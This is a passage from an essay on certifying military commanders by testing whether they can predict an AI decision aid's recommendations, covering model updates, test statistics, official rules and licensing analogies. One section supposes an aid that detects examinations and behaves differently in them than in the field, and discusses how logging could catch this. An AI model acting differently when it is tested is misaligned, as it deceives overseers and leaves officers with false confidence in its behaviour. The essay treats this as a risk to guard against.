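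Bansal and colleagues measure an update by its compatibility score:

> compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Researchers trained models to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version of one model was clearly better overall, but its compatibility with the first was only 40%.

Newer systems show the same pattern. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new versions of small language models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Across five updates, between 24.7% and 29.3% of the answers that had been right became wrong, although overall accuracy rose in four of the five. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy rose by only 2.1 percentage points, but 365 right answers became wrong and about 430 wrong ones became right. At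 least 26% of the answers therefore changed, and an officer who knew every old answer and expected the new version to repeat them would be wrong on at least that many.

These models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning. A more recent product changed less. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested language models that judged how relevant documents were to a search. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite replaced version 3.1, it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older model had judged correctly. The rate also varied with the prompt. When another Gemini model was upgraded, 4.8% of its correct judgements became wrong under one prompt and 11.5% under another. A tester therefore can't rely on a figure from a published comparison and has to measure the change in the aid itself.

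Compatibility is also too lenient for a prediction test, because it counts only new mistakes. Suppose engineers correct the river-crossing aid so that it discounts old enemy reports. Compatibility could be perfect, but an officer who had learned about the flaw would now predict wrongly, while one who had assumed that the aid reasons like a planner would start to predict correctly. The tester should therefore count every changed recommendation, including improvements.

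Some changes come without an announcement. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check in which database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests a silent change to the infrastructure, although ordinary randomness in the model's output could also explain the failure. A new data feed can also change what the aid recommends, even if the aid itself stays the same. If the engineers introduced a new form that listed damaged bridges in the status line, the aid would stop sending vehicles across them, and officers would have to learn why.

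Two copies of the same aid can also start to give different outputs. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who enters identical patient details at two hospitals and gets different diagnoses because each hospital has updated its copy with local data. A commander who moves to another headquarters might have the same problem, so the certificate should name the copy as well as the version.

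After an update, the tester can run the old and new versions on every stored case and list the recommendations that changed. If the recommendation changed in 12 of the 100 river-crossing cases, officers could study those 12 and then take a short test on new cases of the same kind, mixed with some where the recommendation stayed the same.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports an experiment that supports showing people where the old and new versions differ. Participants corrected a program that collected coloured balls on a grid, then judged whether an update had improved it. Some saw both versions on the grid where they had made the corrections, and others saw them on the grid where the versions' scores differed most. When an update had made the program worse across 18 grids, the first group recognized this 42.0% of the time and the second 72.7%. The two groups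 rated the explanations they saw about equally. The game was simple, and participants judged which version was better without predicting either version's moves, so the result only suggests that officers would predict a new version better after seeing where it differs from the old one.

Armies may not allow enough time for retesting. Kane and Chaudhry report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that the Pentagon's strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release, and that in May 2026 it increased the number of companies whose models can run on its most secret networks from one to eight. If an aid retrains continuously, there may be no stable version to test. Returning to the old version doesn't fully solve the problem, since officers who have learned the new one would have to adjust again.

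### Forgetting and coaching

An officer's understanding of the aid can change even if the aid doesn't. Officers probably forget exceptions first, as Javaux argued about pilots. After months of routine use, an officer may no longer remember that the aid reads only the status line.

A random retest would consist mostly of routine cases, so the officer could forget the exception and still get nearly the same score. A short retest made up mainly of exceptions would reveal the gap and refresh the officer's memory. But each retest uses up items and gives candidates practice, so later scores partly reflect familiarity with the test.

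Leaked items have a similar effect. Suppose an officer would get 60% of a 60-item test right, but has already seen the answers to 20 of the items. The expected score is then 20 + 0.6 × 40 = 44 out of 60, or 73%. The tester can check for leaks by mixing old items with new ones based on the same facts about the aid. If a group of officers gets 95% of the old items right but only 65% of the new ones, the old items have probably leaked.

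Writing new items is fairly easy, because the tester can change the places, dates and units in an old one and run the aid to get the answer. But the aid has a limited number of behaviors worth testing, and officers will tell one another that there is always a question about an old enemy report. That is fine if it teaches them how the aid handles old reports. But some will learn only to recognize the question in an examination, and like the pilots who forgot to disconnect the autothrottle, they may not use the knowledge when they need it.

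### One case in 500

Suppose the river-crossing aid treats a blank status line as "open", and one case in 500 contains a report with a blank line. If the tester draws 60 cases at random from a large supply, each has a 499 in 500 chance of not containing one:

> chance that the test contains no such case = (499/500)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.89

About 89% of such tests would therefore not measure whether officers know this habit. The tester would need about 1,500 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one that shows it. Even if a 60-item test included one, an officer who missed only that item would score 98%. But a headquarters that consulted the aid 50 times a day would see a blank line about once every ten days.

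The tester should search for such cases instead of waiting for them to turn up. Running the aid costs much less than testing people, so the tester could run it on 50,000 past reports and compare each recommendation with the one implied by a short written account of how the aid is supposed to work. About 100 of the reports would contain a blank line, and the comparison would reveal those where it changed the recommendation. The tester could then put one or two of these reports in every examination.

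This method finds only departures that occur in the reports the tester runs. It also requires an account precise enough to predict the aid's outputs, and there may be no such account for an aid built on a large language model.

### An aid that behaves differently when tested

These remedies all assume that the aid behaves the same way in a test as in the field. Language models are getting better at detecting tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge one model's alignment because its output so often mentioned that it was being tested.

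A model that can recognize a test might not behave differently in it, but it could. Suppose a new version of the river-crossing aid, built on a language model, recommends waiting when two reports conflict and the session looks like an examination. In real operations, it ignores the conflict and picks the faster road. An officer who studies the examination cases will learn that conflicting reports lead to "wait", and may score 100% on the test.

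That officer is worse off than one who never studied the aid. In Norman's terms, the officer's mental model is accurate for the aid as tested but not for the aid in the field. When the aid recommends north there, the officer will conclude that the reports agree, because a conflict would have led to "wait" in every case the officer has seen. More practice would only make the officer more confident. Held-out and counterfactual items can't reveal the problem either, because the tester gets the correct answers by running the aid in the same setting.

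Officers might also learn the wrong habits from an examination copy that has different settings from the field copy or lacks its live data, even if the aid doesn't detect the test.

A tester can guard against this by using inputs from past operations as test items and the aid's recorded recommendations as the answer key, without running the aid again. The tester can also rerun some of those cases in the examination setting. If the recommendations change more than they do between ordinary repeated runs, something about the setting affects the aid, and its answers there can't serve as a key. If they don't, that is only partly reassuring, because the aid may treat a real report as real even in the examination setting. An aid that has never been used in war also has no wartime records to test against.

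### Recording predictions in daily use

An army can keep measuring after the examination by having officers record a prediction before the aid shows its answer. CSET already recommends routinely logging how operators use decision aids and how well the aids work. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which people make their own decision, see the AI's advice and then decide again. The officer would add one step:

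1. Record his or her own choice.
2. Predict the aid's recommendation and say how confident the prediction is.
3. See the recommendation and decide.

The officer makes their own choice before predicting the aid's output, so that the prediction doesn't influence the choice. As in the examination, having the officer's own choice also lets the tester score cases of disagreement separately.

Such a log could reveal several of these failures as they happen. Suppose an officer has predicted the aid correctly 85% of the time, then gets only 26 of the next 40 right. If nothing had changed, a result that bad would occur about once in 700 times. The log can't show whether the aid, the conditions or the officer changed, but if everyone's accuracy fell on the same day, an unannounced update is a likely cause. The officer's recent results should be compared with their earlier log rather than their examination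 score, because the examination was designed to include more difficult cases.

The log also covers the aid's behaviour in real use, which an examination may not. The predictions should go into a separate system that the aid can't read, because they could otherwise influence its recommendation or reveal that someone is checking it.

Speed limits how much officers can record. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign in 2026. Officers asked to predict every recommendation at that pace, one every 86 seconds, would probably start entering whatever was quickest. They could instead predict a randomly chosen one in 20, or about 50 a day. But a departure that occurs once in 500 recommendations would then appear in the log about once in 10,000, or every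 ten days at the same pace.

Operators also can't use a log to anticipate the first failure of its kind. If the aid changes its behaviour only in combat, years of peacetime predictions will show nothing wrong, and the first sign may be a recommendation that the commander has minutes to accept or reject.

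## Using prediction tests to certify commanders

Armed forces already expect officers to understand the AI they use, but their published rules give little idea of how anyone should check.

### What official rules require

In 2022 the British Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles for AI. One is that AI systems and their outputs must be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals". The ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, turns the principles into instructions, which apply to software for developing courses of action. Project teams must identify each group of people who deal with a system and work out how well each group needs to understand it. Training must include unusual cases that strain the human-machine team, so that users learn the system's limits and how far to trust it.

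As evidence, each major defence organisation must produce an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable records. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, guidance for suppliers also calls for "system cards", which document a system's risks and operating setting. Most of this evidence concerns the system. Teams must set performance targets for the AI and show, with confidence that matches the risk, that it meets them. JSP 936 sets no such target for the people who use the AI, and in 2024 the ministry had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role.

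*The UK's AI Principles*, a discussion tool that the ministry's research laboratory helped create, raises but doesn't answer the question of how much understanding is enough for an operator or a commander. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) says that Britain's 2024 guidance proposes certifying operators, but the mandatory part of JSP 936 contains no certification scheme.

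The main US text is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but gives no way to measure those levels. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the phrase into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive covers only weapons, not an aid that advises on where to cross a river. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software for selecting targets should also count as a weapon system, which would bring in some decision aids but not the river-crossing aid.

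On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and it is unclear whether it met the deadline. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hasty revision could cut testing short and limit commanders' judgement. He asked six questions, including one about friendly fire caused by decision aids' recommendations, but none about how the Pentagon would test officers' understanding.

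The Pentagon also has a 2024 framework for testing how well people and a system work together, known as human-systems integration, but it is meant for evaluating systems rather than licensing officers. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the rules for buying military software include no fixed step for verifying human oversight of a targeting system before development begins in earnest. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV.

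Holland Michel distinguished an AI system's predictability from its understandability, or whether people can follow its reasons. He asked how much of each a particular use requires and how anyone could guarantee it. Diplomats have since moved away from requiring predictability even in general terms. American and Russian delegates had the words "predictably" and "reliably" removed from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons in September 2026, according to Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian article that cites the Washington Post.

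An army that wanted to certify its commanders would have to design the certificate itself, because none of these texts sets a measurable threshold for a person's understanding. They also don't describe any armed force that makes officers predict an aid's outputs, although a force could be doing so without publishing it. Civilian rules leave a similar gap. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 British and EU documents on assuring AI in public services and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave providers and public bodies to choose many of the measures and thresholds.

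### What the certificate would claim

A certificate for the river-crossing aid might read as follows.

> On 2 March, Colonel A. Marsh showed that she can predict the recommendations of the river-crossing aid, version 3.2, as installed at 4th Brigade headquarters, and can recognize its four known hazards. This certificate is valid for 12 months, or until an update changes the aid's recommendations.

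This is much narrower than a claim that the colonel understands AI, or even this aid, because a test can't support a broader claim. Between examinations, a log of her predictions in daily use can show whether she still predicts as accurately as she did on the test.

The army has to decide whether to test the commander, the staff or both. JSP 936 treats the human side of a system as a team extending well beyond the individual operator. In a headquarters, staff officers may enter the reports and read the full output, while the commander hears a two-minute summary. The staff are then best placed to notice a problem, so testing only the commander would miss them. But a commander who isn't tested might not know which questions to ask the staff.

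Testing the whole headquarters as a group has a different weakness, because the group could pass on the knowledge of one well-informed major, who might then leave for another posting. So each commander and staff member should pass alone, and then take part in a joint exercise. In that exercise, the tester could mention a destroyed bridge in the remarks of a road report that only the staff can see, and check whether they warn the commander before the decision.

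### Drawing the cases

The cases should come from exercises, and a panel of planners should judge which recommendations were bad. In half of the cases, the aid's recommendation should differ from the officer's own decision.

Each officer disagrees with the aid on different cases, so the tester has to find those cases for each officer. Suppose an officer and the aid agree 75% of the time. Before the course, the officer decides what to do in 60 cases. About 15 of those decisions will differ from the aid's recommendations, and the tester adds 15 cases where the two agree to make a test of 30.

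With a pass mark of 24 out of 30, the commander in the earlier scoring example, who rarely predicted the aid correctly when the two disagreed, would pass about half the time on a random set of cases but only about one time in 200 on a balanced set.

The people who teach the course should not write the questions. JSP 936 already has a similar rule for the AI itself. It requires teams to keep the data for the final check separate from the training data, and to have a separate team run that check. An examiner should answer to neither the company that sells the aid nor the officer's own brigade, because both have an interest in high pass rates.

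### Choosing the questions

The examination could have three parts.

| Part | Questions | What the officer does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 30 | Predicts the recommendation | 24 right |
| Hazards | 12 counterfactual questions, three on each of four hazards | Predicts what the aid would recommend after a stated change | Two of three right on every hazard |
| Decisions | 6 cases, three with bad recommendations | Names the report the recommendation depends on, says what to check, then accepts or overrules it | Two of three right among the bad recommendations, and two of three among the good ones |

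The four hazards are that the aid reads only the status line of a road report, treats a blank status line as "open", treats every enemy report as current, and keeps using yesterday's road reports if its connection to the engineers' database fails. A random set of forward questions might not test for any of these.

Each hazard needs several questions because an officer could guess the right answer to a single one. Someone who guesses among the three possible recommendations has a 26% chance of getting at least two of three questions right, and about a 0.5% chance of doing so on all four hazards. An officer who knows the hazards and answers each question correctly 95% of the time would pass this part 97% of the time. In each set of three, two of the changes should alter the recommendation, so that an officer who just repeats the original answer gets only one right. However, an officer who knows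 three hazards and guesses on the fourth still has a 26% chance of passing.

The examination includes a decision part because predicting a recommendation is different from judging whether it is right. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) reports that many military systems rely on a person to correct the machine's mistakes, but that testers generally don't check effectively whether people do so. Testers also often don't test for the opposite error, in which a person overrules a machine that was right. The examination therefore needs good recommendations as well as bad ones.

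Six cases are too few to measure judgement precisely. An officer who decided each one by tossing a coin would reach both pass marks a quarter of the time. The officer's stated reasons give the examiner more evidence, but planners have to mark them, and two planners may disagree about what the officer should have checked.

An officer has to pass each part separately. If the parts were combined into one score, an officer could answer all 42 prediction questions correctly, accept all three bad recommendations without naming any reports, and still score at least 42 out of 48, or 88%.

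### How many questions, and what pass mark

An army might want to certify that an officer predicts the aid correctly at least 90% of the time. The shortest way to show this is a test with no errors allowed. An officer whose true accuracy is 90% has a 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, chance of getting 29 questions right in a row. If a candidate does it, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that his or her accuracy is above 90%. In general, the number of questions *n* has to satisfy:

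> (accuracy to be shown)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For 90%, 95% and 99% accuracy, that takes 29, 59 and 299 questions respectively.

A test that allows no errors fails many of the people it should pass. An officer who is right 95% of the time has only a 23% chance of answering 29 questions without a mistake. Even one who is right 98% of the time would fail 44% of the time.

Lowering the pass mark lets more good candidates pass, but also more weak ones. The table shows how an officer's chance of passing depends on their true accuracy on the test's mix of cases.

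| Test | Officer at 70% | Officer at 85% | Officer at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, 24 to pass | 16% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 60 questions, 48 to pass | 6% | 89% | Over 99% |
| 80 questions, 63 to pass | 5% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 29 questions, no errors | Under 0.1% | 1% | 23% |
| 59 questions, no errors | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 5% |

Suppose the army regards 70% accuracy as too low and 85% as good enough. With 30 questions and a pass mark of 24, it would certify about one in six officers at 70% and reject a similar share of those at 85%. Raising the pass mark would certify fewer weak officers but reject more good ones. Only a longer test reduces both error rates, and getting each down to 5% takes about 80 questions.

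Retakes weaken this protection. An officer who predicts 70% of outputs correctly and can take three different versions of the 30-question test has a 41% chance of passing at least one. An army that allows retakes should require more training between attempts and record how many attempts each officer makes.

These figures also hold only if the questions are independent. If ten of the 30 test the same tendency of the aid, an officer who doesn't know about it may get all ten wrong, so the examiner learns less from those ten than from ten independent questions. Adding more questions on the same few facts doesn't solve this problem.

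Senior officers have little time, and the time needed for testing grows quickly. If each decision or prediction takes two minutes, the 60 decisions before the course take two hours and the 30 forward questions take one. The hazard part adds about 25 minutes, and the decision part adds another hour at ten minutes a case. The total is nearly four and a half hours, and a joint exercise would fill most of a second day. To show 99% accuracy with 299 forward questions, half of them cases of disagreement, the officer would first have to decide about 600 cases, and the forward part alone would take 30 hours.

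Generals won't spend 30 hours taking a test, so an examination can't realistically certify 99% accuracy. An army could save some time with a sequential test, a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed for inspecting wartime production. The examiner scores each answer immediately and stops once the result is clear. To limit the chances of passing an officer with 70% accuracy and of failing one with 85% accuracy to about 5% each, the test needs roughly 40 to 45 questions on average for officers at either level, instead of 80. Officers between those levels need around 65.

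If the examination still has to be shorter, the army should cut forward questions before hazard questions. Forward questions estimate how often an officer's predictions are right. A commander who is right slightly less often than the army would like, but knows that the aid ignores the age of enemy reports, is probably safer than one who is right often enough but doesn't know this.

### What pilots and reactor operators have to show

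Other professions already license people to operate particular machines. An airline captain needs a type rating, a qualification to fly one type of aircraft. An examiner questions the candidate about the aircraft's systems, then watches them handle normal flight and failures, usually in a simulator. Under European rules the rating lasts a year, and the pilot must pass another check to renew it.

A type rating only partly tests whether a pilot can predict what the automation will do, because a pilot can handle a failure correctly by following the checklist. This may help explain why experienced pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study had large gaps in their knowledge of the flight computers. An army that modelled its certificate on the type rating would need to also ask commanders to predict what the AI system will do.

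The examinations for reactor operators in the United States come closer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a catalogue of the knowledge and abilities that these examinations draw on. For most plant systems, it lists the ability to predict how readings will change when an operator uses the controls. It also lists the ability to predict the effects of particular malfunctions and then use the plant's procedures to deal with them. The decision part of the commander's examination is meant to reproduce this pairing of a prediction with an action.

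The standard written exam for a reactor operator has 75 questions and a pass mark of 80%. A candidate with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly would pass about 4% of the time, compared with 16% on the 30-question test for commanders. Candidates also take an operating test, which includes responding to simulated faults as a crew, though each person is marked individually. The licence covers a particular plant and lasts six years. During that time, operators must pass an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years.

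Reactors and airliners are easier to examine than decision aids because engineers designed them to respond in known ways, so the examiner has an answer key that doesn't depend on a panel's opinion. When a pump fails, pressure and temperature change in ways that follow from physics, and a written procedure defines the right action, whereas no procedure settles whether a commander should cross in the north. Changes to a plant also go through formal review, while a supplier can replace the model behind a decision aid in an afternoon. Decision aids are also more likely than reactors to face an enemy looking for ways to make them behave unexpectedly.

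Predictions about a decision aid are easier to check than predictions about a reactor. An examiner can't cause a meltdown in a real reactor to check an answer, and so depends on a simulator that may be wrong in extreme conditions. An army can run the actual aid on thousands of invented crossings safely and at little cost. These runs show what the aid would recommend, but not whether the recommendation is good.

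Both professions also had decades of accidents and near misses to show which kinds of knowledge matter. An army writing its first examination for a decision aid would have to guess at some of the hazards and should expect to revise its list of them after each exercise.

### Objections

A certificate could encourage officers to approve the aid's recommendations without checking them. A colonel who has shown she can predict the aid may feel entitled to approve its recommendations quickly, and her superiors may give her less time because she is qualified. The decision part of the test reduces this danger by failing officers who accept bad recommendations, but can't remove it, because an officer who checks reports carefully in an examination may not do so at three in the morning with a column waiting. The certificate should therefore come with a minimum time for each kind of decision. If operations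 move too fast for that, the officer's approval adds little, even if she is certified.

The new American targeting doctrine makes certification harder. According to NDTV, it describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, whereas at present a person starts the action. An officer monitoring such a system has to notice when to step in, often without a recommendation to accept or reject. The examination would need cases in which the AI is already acting and the officer has to predict what it will do next and decide whether to stop it.

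Another objection is that certificates shift blame onto the commander. When a certified commander approves a disastrous crossing, the supplier and the ministry can point out that she passed the test. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Under JSP 936, the operator is in principle not solely responsible for an AI system's behaviour.

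A well-kept certificate could also protect the officer. It would record which hazards the examination covered, which version of the aid it used and who approved the questions. If the crossing failed because of a hazard nobody had told her about, the record would show who should have found it. This works only if investigators outside the chain of command can see the record, and if officers can refuse, without harming their careers, to use an aid they can't predict. An army unwilling to accept those conditions would probably use the certificate mainly to assign blame.

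Requiring a certificate might also lead an army to choose a simple aid over a better one. Suppose officers correctly predict 95% of aid A's recommendations and 75% of aid B's, but ten in every 100 of A's recommendations are bad, compared with four in every 100 of B's. If officers catch five of A's bad recommendations and one of B's, five bad plans get through with A and three with B. An army that bought whichever aid its officers could pass the test on would choose A and get worse plans.

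An army should choose between aids by the quality of the decisions that officers make with them, not by the pass mark. It should count the good recommendations that officers reject as well as the bad ones they accept. For an aid that is hard to predict exactly, the examination can ask coarser questions, such as which constraints its plan will respect. Suppliers would still have some reason to make their aids simpler, since they would know that buyers prefer aids with high pass rates. That has some benefit, because when two aids lead to equally good decisions, the one that officers can predict is easier to correct when conditions change.

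A prediction test doesn't have to be very accurate to be worth using for certification, because the alternatives are weak. A ministry that asks for "suitably qualified" staff will probably accept a course certificate, which shows only that the officer attended. It could also ask officers how well they understand the aid, but people's ratings of their own understanding are unreliable and can be too high or too low.

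Suppose 100 officers have finished a course. Half predict the aid's outputs with 70% accuracy and half with 85%. If the army requires only attendance, it certifies all 100, including the 50 weaker officers it would prefer not to certify. If it uses the 30-question test, about 50 pass, of whom about eight are weak. About eight good officers fail and need another attempt. The test produces many errors, but it reduces the share of weak officers among those certified from 50% to 16%.

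An officer who fails the test need not lose command. JSP 936 already requires supervision for staff until they are competent, so the officer could keep using the aid alongside someone who has passed.

This argument assumes that officers who predict the aid better also make better decisions with it. No study of commanders has shown that, and the experiments with apartment prices and photographs of meals give reasons to doubt it. An army can test this assumption before careers depend on the examination. It could give the examination to a group of officers a month before a large exercise, keep the scores from their superiors, and have the organizers arrange for the aid to make some bad recommendations. It would then compare each officer's score on each part with the number of bad recommendations the officer caught and the number of good ones the officer rejected. If officers with high scores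 on the forward part did no better, the army should drop that part and use the hour for more decision cases.
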